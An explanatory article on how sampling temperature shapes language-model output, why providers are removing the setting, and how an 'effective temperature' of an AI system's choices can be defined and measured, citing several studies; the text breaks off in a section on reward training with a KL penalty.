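# Sampling temperature and the effective temperature of an AI system's choices

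## What the temperature setting does

Sampling temperature is a number that sets how randomly a language model picks each piece of text it writes. Developers set it in the request they send to the model, usually to a value between 0 and 2, and most documentation describes low values as more precise and high values as more creative. The setting acts on each pick individually, and the model makes hundreds or thousands of picks in a single answer. An AI product's final action, such as granting a refund or deleting a file, can be much more predictable than the setting suggests, and sometimes much less.

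### From scores to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step it takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the token's logit. Logits can be large or small, positive or negative, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax formula converts them:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. The program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new logits for the longer text, and the process repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end. Early draws therefore matter more than late ones. For example, a model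 whose first word happened to be "Yes" will usually go on to write reasons for yes.

Temperature enters the formula in one way only, as the number that divides each logit. Its effect is easiest to see by comparing two tokens:

p_i / p_j = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

At a given temperature T, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. A small T widens the gaps, so the top token gets nearly all the probability, while a very large T shrinks them until all tokens are about equally likely.

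At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Outputs can still vary at this setting, because rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Anthropic's migration guide for the model Claude Opus 5 warns developers that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching text for newcomers, slightly overstates the case by describing the setting as purely deterministic.

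### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table adds two other temperatures and a second model whose logits are 10, 1 and 0.

| Logits | T | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
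| 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.011 | 0.007 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 takes the first model's leading token from near-certainty to roughly an even chance. The same change hardly affects the second model. At T = 2, which most developers would consider hot, the second model still picks its leading token 98 times in 100. The temperature would have to reach about 6.9 before that token's probability fell to 0.67, the first model's figure at T = 1.

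So temperature rescales the gaps that already exist between a model's logits. Where those gaps are wide, as they often are in trained models, temperature can add randomness only at settings that would ruin the rest of the text. At T = 1, the softmax uses the logits unchanged, so the draw follows the model's own probabilities, whether those are flat or sharply peaked. This setting does not represent a fixed amount of randomness. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten and sampling at T = 10 would give exactly the same probabilities as sampling the original logits at T = 1. Two models at the same setting can therefore differ enormously in how much their output varies.

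Real output follows much the same pattern as the arithmetic. Researchers at the University of New Mexico asked a model for an unconventional name for a cat, three times at each of three temperatures. All three answers were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame" at 0.2, and they still were at 0.7, more than triple the temperature. The names changed substantially only at 1.4, when the model offered SpaghettiOs, Zorblax and Sir Whiskerclaw.

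The same authors question whether temperature controls creativity, citing Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024), who scored model outputs at different temperatures on four measures. Temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence, and showed no relationship with cohesion or typicality. Higher settings gave more variety, but a fair part of it was incoherence.

Another of their demonstrations bears more directly on what a system ends up doing. They asked Qwen3:14b, an open model that they ran locally, to explain where the Japanese name Kannon comes from, and printed two answers at each of the temperatures 0.2, 0.7 and 1.4. The wording and emphasis varied, but all six answers traced the name from the Sanskrit Avalokiteśvara through the Chinese Guanyin. One of the answers at 1.4 had the Sanskrit name in the wrong script, an error that a reader could easily miss. They chose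 these six answers as representative, so the answers only illustrate the point. Still, because the question had a settled answer, temperature had very little effect on the substance of the responses.

Requests often include two related settings, top-p and top-k, along with temperature. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, and discards the rest. In the example from Google's *Content generation parameters*, tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 keeps only the first two. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities.

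### What stands between a token and an action

Few products now pass a model's first draft straight to the user. The model is usually part of a larger system, which here means the model and anything around it that samples, selects, votes, retries or runs tools. One example is a coding agent that an engineer has asked to repair a failing program.

Before it starts on the program, the model writes reasoning text, which is often much longer than the answer. It samples this text token by token, just as it samples the answer, and the answer depends on what the reasoning contains. Some models always reason first. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that developers cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5.

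The agent also uses tools to run tests, search files or look things up, and each result is added to the text from which the model computes its next logits. A failed test is strong evidence, so two runs that began with different guesses may well arrive at the same fix once the same error message appears in both. The runs may also diverge if the agent opens a file in one but not in the other.

The software around the model can start several attempts at the same repair and use a scorer to rank them. The scorer can be a set of tests, a second model acting as judge, or a reward model, which developers train to predict which outputs deserve a high score. If the task has a short answer, such as a number, the system can act on the answer that most attempts reached. If an attempt fails outright, the system can try again.

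Providers now sell many of these parts ready-made. Since October 2026, developers have been able to let an Anthropic agent write a "workflow", a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results. Developers can also have the server evaluate each tool call an agent proposes, then run it, deny it or pause for a person's approval. Another setting sends a request to a different model if the first one refuses it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as trained to divide work among subagents that run in parallel.

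Temperature affects every attempt and every line of reasoning, since they all consist of sampled tokens. But it is not part of the rules that determine which attempt is chosen, how votes are counted or when to try again. A developer could hold T fixed, change any one of those rules, and get a system whose final actions vary much more or much less from run to run.

### Providers withdraw the setting

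On a growing number of models developers can no longer choose the number at all. The restrictions began modestly. In August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request, so that developers had to pick one. In Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* the company left the control in place but strongly recommended keeping it at 1.0. Google explained that it had optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for that value, and that a lower one might cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. (Looping is not peculiar to low settings. In the New Mexico samples it was at 1.4 that Qwen3, composing a deliberately bad opening sentence for a novel, got stuck on the phrase "exasperatingly exiguous".)

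Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released on 16 April 2026. According to the migration guide, from Opus 4.7 onward the API rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, returning a 400 error. In its entry for the release day, Anthropic mentions only "API breaking changes" and refers developers to that guide. In the 28 May entry for Claude Opus 4.8, it names the three parameters and says the rule is the same as for Opus 4.7.

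The rest of the company's range followed within months. Claude Sonnet 5 came out under the same rule on 30 June, and on 20 August Anthropic dropped the three parameters from the main request methods of its Python library. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling parameters among five settings that produce an error. On 7 October Anthropic warned that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could break on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, because temperature, top-p and top-k can each return a 400 error. Some older models still accept a temperature setting. For instance, a note of 3 November about watermarks covers developers who set a non-default temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

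OpenAI's models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before they answer. OpenAI instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever this setting is anything but "none". Developers can therefore set the temperature only on models that offer "none", and only with reasoning turned off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

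Google now classes the three parameters as deprecated and requires developers to remove them for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores any custom value left in a request. In an article on the change, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that a request can stay valid while the application loses a control it relied on. A team that had set temperature to 0 in the hope of repeatable answers would get no error message telling them that the setting was being ignored.

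None of this has made the models deterministic. Anthropic returns errors only for values other than the default, so the models still sample, but at a temperature the company chooses. In place of the temperature setting, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* recommends using the prompt to guide the model's behaviour, and offers an effort setting for how much it thinks. Both change what the model writes, and therefore the logits, but not the rule for drawing from them.

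### The randomness of the whole

An older use of "temperature" in machine learning was closer to what people usually want to know about an AI system. The term comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a physical system is in each of its energy states. A cold system stays near its lowest energy, and it spreads out over more states as it heats up. Researchers at the University of New Mexico trace the term's route into machine learning through early reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. There the softmax ranged over actions, and the scores were typically estimates of how much reward each action would bring. At a low temperature, the program nearly always took the action it rated highest, while at a high temperature it often took actions it rated lower.

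A language model applies the same formula to tokens. A token's logit reflects how likely it is to be the next piece of text, rather than how good the resulting action would be, and either the wording or the decision can be more random than the other. A customer-service model might word its decision in a thousand ways and grant the refund every time. Or it might write two hundred tokens with near-certainty and then reach one token, "approve" or "reject", where the two leading logits are equal. The two options are then equally likely at every temperature above zero, because a gap of zero divided by any T is still zero.

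When a system also uses reasoning, several attempts, a scorer and a set of tools, nobody can tell from the request how much the final action will vary, even if the provider still allows the request to set a temperature. If that number is not the randomness of the whole system, then what does the system's randomness mean?

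## What it means for a whole system's choices to be random

Suppose a factory lets an AI system choose between two suppliers of the same part whenever stock runs low. A manager might call the system random because it splits its orders between the two, because it switches suppliers when someone rephrases the request, or because it often chooses the higher quote. These are different properties, and a system can have any one without the others.

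The split in the orders is a matter of choice entropy, the spread of a system's final choices over repeated runs, whatever the options are worth. If the system picks option i with probability p_i, its choice entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. A system that always orders from the same supplier has an entropy of 0. One that splits its orders 90 to 10 between two suppliers has an entropy of 0.33, and one that splits them evenly has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

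Rephrasing the request tests repeatability. When the request stays exactly the same, entropy already covers repeatability. For example, two runs of the 90-to-10 system agree 82% of the time. But a system can answer each wording the same way every time and still give opposite answers to two wordings that mean the same thing. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) found a large effect of this kind in a bluffing game. Each player holds a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. When GPT-4o-mini played against itself under the original instructions, it bluffed on 8% of hands worth 3 or less. It bluffed on 67% of them under a formal description of the same game, and on 65% under a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 58% and 59% under all three.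 The wordings were not exactly equivalent, since only the original used the word "bluff" and only the other two spelled out the legal range of claims each round. The sampling temperature was 1 throughout, so it can't explain the change in GPT-4o-mini's bluffing.

Passing over the cheaper quote is a failure of sensitivity to value, and assessing that failure requires a definition of value. A utility index is the scale someone uses to judge a system's choices. For the factory, it might be dollars saved per order. Sensitivity is how much an option's probability of being chosen rises as it scores higher on that index.

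A single choice reveals little about how sensitive a system is to changes in its options. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which a language model picks whichever of two diaper brands has the higher probability, and one of them, Pampers, cuts its price. If the probability of Pampers goes from 0.49 to 0.51, the pick flips and the model looks very responsive to price. If it goes from 0.01 to 0.49, the pick stays the same and the model looks indifferent, although the price cut changed the probability far more.

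### Wording and decision

Because the text of an answer determines the choice, the entropy of that text divides exactly into two parts:

H(text) = H(choice) + H(text given choice)

The last term is the average entropy of the wording once the choice is known. The customer-service model that grants every refund but words its decision in a thousand equally likely ways produces text with an entropy of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, all of it from the wording. If a second system used 500 of those wordings to mean "approve" and 500 to mean "reject", its text would also have 6.9 nats, but 0.7 would come from the choice and 6.2 from the wording. A third system that answers with the single word "approve" or "reject", each half the time, has only 0.7 nats in its text, but its decisions are as unpredictable as the second system's. Someone comparing the outputs by eye would probably misjudge which systems' decisions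 are more random.

The probabilities inside a single run can also mislead. Sun and Zhang call the first token that settles the decision the "pivot token", and they point out that its probabilities depend on the text the model has already sampled. Suppose half of a system's runs open with an argument for approval, after which "approve" has a probability of 0.99, and the other half open with an argument against, after which it has a probability of 0.01. The pivot token is almost certain in every run, with an entropy of 0.06 nats. Over all the runs, though, the system approves half the time and its choice entropy is 0.69 nats, because most of the randomness comes from the reasoning sampled before the pivot token.

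Sun and Zhang prove that the pivot probabilities, averaged over many runs, equal the true distribution of choices, provided the model samples at temperature 1 from its full vocabulary. The average also converges faster than a count of final answers. When they had a model simulate shoppers facing different prices, averaging needed about a twentieth of the computation that counting did to reach sufficiently accurate estimates. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and applies only to one model writing one answer. When software takes a vote among several answers or retries the ones that failed, no single token determines the final action.

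### A definition of effective temperature

Sensitivity to value can be put as a number. For two options A and B, write

log[P(A) / P(B)] = b + (U(A) − U(B)) / τ

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 1 means that the system picks A 73% of the time, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. U is the utility index. The constant b is a lean towards A that is unrelated to utility, perhaps because A comes first on the list. The effective temperature, τ, is the difference in utility that moves the log-odds by one. When τ is small, slight differences in utility determine the choice, and when τ is large, they barely affect it.

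The sampling temperature T has no units, but τ is measured in the units of the utility index. The table shows how often three versions of the factory's system would order from supplier A, depending on how much money A saves.

| Saving from choosing A | τ = $10, b = 0 | τ = $10, b = 2 | τ = $100, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$20 | 12% | 50% | 45% |
| $0 | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| $10 | 73% | 95% | 52% |
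| $30 | 95% | 99% | 57% |

The middle version responds to money just as strongly as the one on its left, but it favors A, so supplier B has to be $20 cheaper before the system is equally likely to choose either. In general, this break-even gap is b times τ. The product is often more useful than b alone because it gives the cost of the standing preference in dollars.

### Where the formula comes from

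Psychologists and economists worked out this equation long before language models existed. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trace it to Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) and to the economist Daniel McFadden's 1972 work on discrete choice. They take from Luce the condition that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on those two options. McFadden's random utility model provides a mechanism that produces such ratios.

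In that model the chooser adds a random shock to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. Write the total for option i as U_i + τε_i, where the shocks ε_i are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Fix the shock to option i. Another option j loses to it whenever ε_j is smaller than (U_i − U_j)/τ + ε_i. Multiply the probabilities of these events over all the rivals, then average over the possible values of ε_i. With the substitution t = exp(−ε_i), the average becomes the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K, where

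K = Σ_j exp((U_j − U_i) / τ)

and 1/K is the softmax formula, with utilities in place of logits and τ in place of T. For two options, the logarithm of the ratio is (U(A) − U(B))/τ. Adding a constant to the utility of A for reasons other than its value gives the term b.

McFadden's shocks stood for whatever the economist couldn't observe about a person. When a language model picks a single token, the shock is real randomness from the sampling step. The definition of τ doesn't depend on the source of the shock, which in a larger system can be anything, including a search that returns different pages on different days.

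Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey applied the idea to game theory in 1995. In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do, and they may also be erratic. In the quantal response model, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λU), where U is the action's expected payoff given how the others behave and λ is 1/τ. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of behaviours in which every player responds to the others in this way. At λ = 0 the players choose uniformly at random, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The basic formula has no term b for a standing preference, so if a player has one, a fit must either leave it unexplained or attribute it to λ.

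Language models don't always keep the odds between two options the same when other options are added, as Luce's condition requires. Buchanan and Foster offered models a choice between two investments, then added a third that was plainly worse than both. A model that kept the odds between the original two the same would have scored 1 on their index of independence, but the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. At the low end, if the effect was the same on every menu, adding the inferior option changed the odds between the other two about fifteenfold. An effective temperature fitted to choices between two options may therefore not apply to longer lists.

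### Hard cases

A purchasing system might toss a fair coin when two quotes are equal and take the cheaper one when they differ by even a cent. Its choice entropy on equal quotes would be 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options, but its effective temperature would be close to zero because the smallest difference in value determines its choice. An experimenter who offered it only equal quotes could not discover this, because when U(A) equals U(B), the term containing τ disappears from the equation and the log-odds equal b for any τ.

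The reverse case is a system that always orders from the first of two suppliers on a list. Its choices never vary, so their entropy is zero, but no saving, however large, would change them. The log-odds don't rise with value, so 1/τ is zero and the effective temperature τ is infinite. All of the system's regularity comes from b, the part of the log-odds that doesn't depend on value. If someone shuffles the list before each order, the same system divides its orders evenly between the suppliers, and the entropy of its choice of supplier rises from zero to the maximum.

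Changing the units changes the numerical value of τ but not the system's behavior. For example, a τ of $10 is the same as a τ of 1,000 cents. An effective temperature is therefore meaningless without its unit, and comparing two tasks with different payoffs requires a common scale. The definition of τ doesn't determine how a system will respond when the actual stakes rise. If every price goes up a hundredfold, the system might still respond to a $10 saving as it did before, or it might respond to percentages and need a $1,000 saving to shift its choices as much.

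Changing the utility index can greatly change τ, even when the system stays the same. Suppose a system always takes the cheapest quote. Its τ is near zero if the index is price, but infinite if the index is delivery speed and speed is unrelated to price in the quotes it sees. If cheaper suppliers tend to be slower, the τ fitted to delivery speed is negative, because faster options are less likely to be chosen. The system follows the same rule in each case, so an effective temperature should always be reported with the index used to calculate it.

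The equation also assumes that each extra dollar saved changes the log-odds by the same amount. A system might instead pick either quote with equal probability when the saving is below $5 and always take the cheaper one when it is above. Its log-odds would be constant below $5 and then jump, so no single τ would describe its choices.

### One setting, many effective temperatures

Buchanan and Foster came closest to measuring τ directly. They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. Returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Each model had to answer with one token, A or B, at temperature 1. For the seven models with downloadable weights, they read the logits of the two answers directly. For the five closed models, they estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

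They treat the logits as the model's utilities and the sampling temperature as the size of the random shock, so a one-token choice has an effective temperature of exactly T by construction. This is correct but of little use to an investor, who wants to know how the choice responds to money. They therefore also relate the gap between the logits to the difference in risk-adjusted return, which is the expected return in percentage points minus a penalty for risk. The slope, κ, is the number of logit units by which the gap grows for each additional point of difference in risk-adjusted return. In the notation used here, τ = T/κ.

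The table gives the paper's estimates of κ and the first-position bias b for the seven open models. The other two columns are calculated from these estimates, with T = 1.

| Model | κ | τ (points of return) | b (lean to first option) | Break-even gap, b × τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 0.7 | −0.57 | 0.4 (to second option) |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.63 | 1.6 | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.31 | 3.2 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
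| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.16 | 6.2 | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 10.2 | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 25.9 | 0.17 | 4.5 |

The effective temperatures differ by a factor of nearly forty, even though the sampling temperature is the same. The smaller Llama model has the weakest lean in log-odds, but its lean takes the largest difference in value to overcome (last column), because the model responds so little to returns.

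The study fitted the penalty for risk separately for each model, and it varied almost fourfold, so each τ describes only how closely a model follows its own apparent taste for risk. An investor with a different taste would use a different index and get different values. The straight line was also only an approximation. It accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation on menus the study had selected for their statistical power, but only 48% to 71% on menus drawn at random. κ was higher for every model on the random menus, by almost half for Qwen 3 (8B), so the effective temperature depended somewhat on the choices used to estimate it.

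To check the method, Buchanan and Foster trained a copy of the smaller Llama model to follow a known utility function with κ set to 1, then estimated κ on menus the model had not seen. The estimate was 1.001.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar spread with gambles. They tested 20 models at temperature 1 on three pairs of lotteries, such as a 33% chance of 100 against a 34% chance of 96. They presented each pair as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with three different requests for an explanation. They either stated the odds or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. That made 324 questions for each model, each asked ten times.

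They then fitted a model of risky choice with a decisiveness parameter, which acts as 1/τ when payoffs are scaled so that the largest is 1. For gains with stated odds, the parameter was 1,000 for GPT-5.1, the highest value the fit allowed, and 832 for DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Among the conversational models, it was 221 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models were given histories of payoffs instead of odds, the value fell to 4.8 for Claude Haiku and 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but was still 460 for GPT-5.1, although the sampling temperature had not changed. A model that reads a history has to estimate the odds itself, and an observer may be unable to tell its miscounts from randomness.

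### Standing preferences in practice

AI systems mostly don't choose at random between equally good options. If they did, b would be zero. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios, so any preference had to come from the label or its position. GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 each picked one position almost every time, and their choices were most predictable when the options were identical.

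Position affects the choice less as the difference in value between the options grows. When the two options were swapped, the open models sometimes chose the same slot again, and so changed portfolio. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where more return came with more risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model. The equation predicts this pattern, because a fixed b matters less as (U(A) − U(B))/τ grows.

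But b changes with the set of menus and with whether the model is asked to reason before answering. For Qwen 3 (8B), the estimated lean was 0.30 towards the first option on one set of menus and 0.97 towards the second on another. When the smaller Llama model reasoned first, its κ rose from 0.04 to 0.18, so it responded more sharply to value, but its lean towards the first option rose by a larger factor, from 0.17 to 2.63. Its τ fell to 5.5 points, while its break-even gap grew from 4.5 points to 14. The system became both less random and more biased, and a single measure of randomness could not have shown both changes.

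Ge and colleagues score these properties separately. Decisiveness is the share of the ten runs that went to the more popular option, averaged over all questions. Order consistency is 1 minus the average change in a lottery's share when the two lotteries swap positions. Prompt consistency is calculated the same way across the three requests for an explanation. The table shows what some artificial systems would score on decisiveness and order consistency with ten runs per question, next to their effective temperature on expected payoff.

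| System | Decisiveness | Order consistency | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.62 | 0.82 | infinite |
| Always takes the first option | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Always takes the better option | 1 | 1 | near zero |
| Always takes the worse option | 1 | 1 | just below zero |

The coin scores 0.62 rather than 0.5 because ten tosses rarely split evenly, and it looks fairly consistent because its result doesn't depend on the order or anything else. The last two rows show that a system can make bad choices with perfect decisiveness and consistency, so these scores can't replace a measure of sensitivity to value.

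Ge and colleagues found that real models were highly decisive nearly everywhere, with reasoning models somewhat more decisive than conversational ones. The two groups differed far more in consistency. Reasoning models hardly reacted to the order of the lotteries or the kind of explanation requested, while conversational models reacted strongly to both. The 360 people in the study looked much less decisive than any model, but the study pooled their answers, so people with firm but differing opinions would look indecisive as a group.

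The index also determines what counts as a standing preference, because the constant b includes whatever the index leaves out. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models and 120 people draw cards repeatedly from four decks. The two good decks had equal expected returns, but one had frequent small penalties and the other had rarer ones. By the last ten rounds, people drew from the two about equally. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the deck with rare penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the one with frequent penalties. If the index measures only expected return, each model's preference between these decks belongs entirely to b. If it also counted penalty frequency, part of that preference would move into U and become a response to value.

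### What a fitted number leaves open

Pechon-Elkins and Chun are the most cautious about interpreting such fits. They collected 1,855 games among seven models and estimated λ, the inverse of τ, for the bluffing game. It ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, or effective temperatures of 1.9 and 0.9 points. They warn that λ has inverse-payoff units, so doubling all the payoffs halves the fitted λ even if every player makes the same moves. They therefore decline to compare λ across payoff scales or with human players.

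Their index also used the wrong payoffs. It rewarded a successful bluff with the number claimed plus two points, following an earlier description of the game, but the actual game paid three points for the higher claim and settled challenges separately. The fitted λ therefore measures how sharply the AIs respond to payoffs they were not being offered, as the authors acknowledge. On games held out from the fit, a model that gave each AI its own fixed rate of bluffing (b in the equation, with no value term) predicted at least as well as every version of quantal response they tried.

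In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, another of the paper's games, the models behaved regularly but had a very high effective temperature. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores more in that round, though both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten throughout the game. Yet the fitted λ was zero for all six models with usable data, with upper limits of 0.002 or less, which implies a τ of at least 500 points in a game whose largest payoff is 5. The models' choices were hardly random, but they followed something other than the paper's index. Because the fit did not allow negative values of λ, even a model that consistently chose against the index would have had a fitted λ of zero.

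All of these estimates include the effect of sampling temperature. Both λ and 1/T multiply values inside the same kind of exponential, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a model gives payoffs more weight and is sampled at a higher temperature, or gives them less weight and is sampled at a lower one. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran a small experiment on the effect of temperature, in which Claude Haiku played ten games against itself at each of four settings. Its bluffing rate on low hands was 57% at 0.3, 65% at 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 55% at 1.0, each with a standard error of about 5 points. They call the test underpowered and the differences consistent with noise.

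More games might not have settled the question either, because a bluffing rate is a poor measure of randomness. At the equilibrium computed in the paper, a player always bluffs when holding 1 or 2 and never when holding 3. The bluffing rate pooled over the three hands is two thirds, even though the hand fully determines whether the player bluffs.

Buchanan and Foster state that their own method has the same difficulty, because sampled choices can't separate κ from T if T is unknown. T will often be unknown now that several providers no longer let developers set or even see the temperature. This matters to anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour, but it doesn't prevent them from measuring effective temperature, since the choices reveal the ratio T/κ, and that ratio governs the system's actions.

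Testing too few kinds of choice can also make a model's parameters hard to estimate. Ge and colleagues fitted four parameters to three pairs of lotteries, and they warn that several combinations can explain the answers about equally well. Their estimate of GPT-5.1's attitude to risk with stated odds is 0.87, which falls outside its own 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35. Estimation is harder still if a system gives the same answer ten times out of ten, because every sufficiently high value of decisiveness fits and the data put only an upper limit on τ.

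### What a good measurement needs

An experimenter has to vary the stakes to find a slope. Equal options reveal only b, and options that are far apart reveal little more than that the system can recognise an obvious winner. In the design that Buchanan and Foster recommend for sampled choices, the information from one run is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. A run at p = 0.5 therefore gives about as much information as 25 runs at p = 0.99. They suggest starting with a broad round of menus, then concentrating repeated runs on choices where the system is nearly undecided. The stakes should still cover the range that matters in use, because the slope may change across it.

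Ge and colleagues ran each question ten times, which is enough to see broad patterns over hundreds of questions but not to establish that a system decides any single question consistently. A system with a 26% chance of rejecting a request on any given run would still approve it in all ten runs about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rejection rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 approvals in a row.

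Shuffling the options separates b from the effect of value. Suppose that supplier A is $10 cheaper, and that the factory's system picks A in 88% of runs when A is listed first and in 50% when A is listed second. The log-odds are 2 and 0. Position bias raised the first figure and lowered the second by the same amount, so their average, 1, is the effect of the $10 saving, and half their difference, also 1, is the position bias. The effective temperature is therefore $10. A further test with a $30 saving should give log-odds of 4 and 2, or 98% and 88%. If it doesn't, a single τ isn't enough to describe the system's choices. The wording of the request needs to be varied too, since choices can depend heavily on it, as GPT-4o-mini's bluffing showed.

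All of this has to happen with the whole system in place, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun learned from their first release, which they have since corrected. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that reasons at length, often reached the limit before it gave an answer and returned nothing. The software that read the responses then entered a default move without reporting it. In the bluffing game the default was a claim of 1, which accounted for 99.5% of Kimi K2's recorded moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. In the prisoner's dilemma it was a defection, and the first release reported well-timed strategic betrayal by Kimi K2 and a λ of 1.10. The corrected version withdraws both findings. It also changes the equilibrium bluffing rate from 34% to two thirds and reverses the result on rewording, where another unreported default had recorded missing data as zero bluffing.

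Those moves are not evidence of Kimi K2's preferences, so it was right to remove them. But the model, the token limit and the software that read the answers formed a system, and that system consistently defected when the model ran out of tokens, regardless of the payoffs. If it had been placing orders for a factory, the default order would have gone to the supplier like any other. A test of such a system should therefore use the same limits, tools, retries and voting rules as in actual use, record the action that takes effect, and log which part of the system produced it.

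## How training makes choices less random at the same setting

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. Next they usually train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then reward it for outputs that score well. The scores can come from a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Each of the later stages can widen the gaps between the model's logits, so the final model can be far more predictable than the base model at the same sampling temperature.

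### What reward training aims for

If a developer maximised only reward, the best possible model would always produce the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

The usual remedy is a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reward training. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives output y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The developer maximises

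J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. The penalty weight β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

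where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. When we put this into J, the reference model cancels:

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)]

The remaining sum is the divergence between π and π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so J is highest when π = π*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, π* is exactly the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A β of 0.05 raises the same evidence to the twentieth power, as if twenty independent judges had given the same verdict. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives developers little help in choosing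 settings such as β.

### From rewards to odds

In the ratio between two outputs, Z cancels. If the choice comes down to a single token, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T:

log[P(A) / P(B)] = (1/T) × (log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose the reference model picks A and B equally often, and A earns 0.2 more reward. The table shows how often the trained model picks A.

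| Penalty weight β | Log-odds at T = 1 | Picks A at T = 1 | Picks A at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
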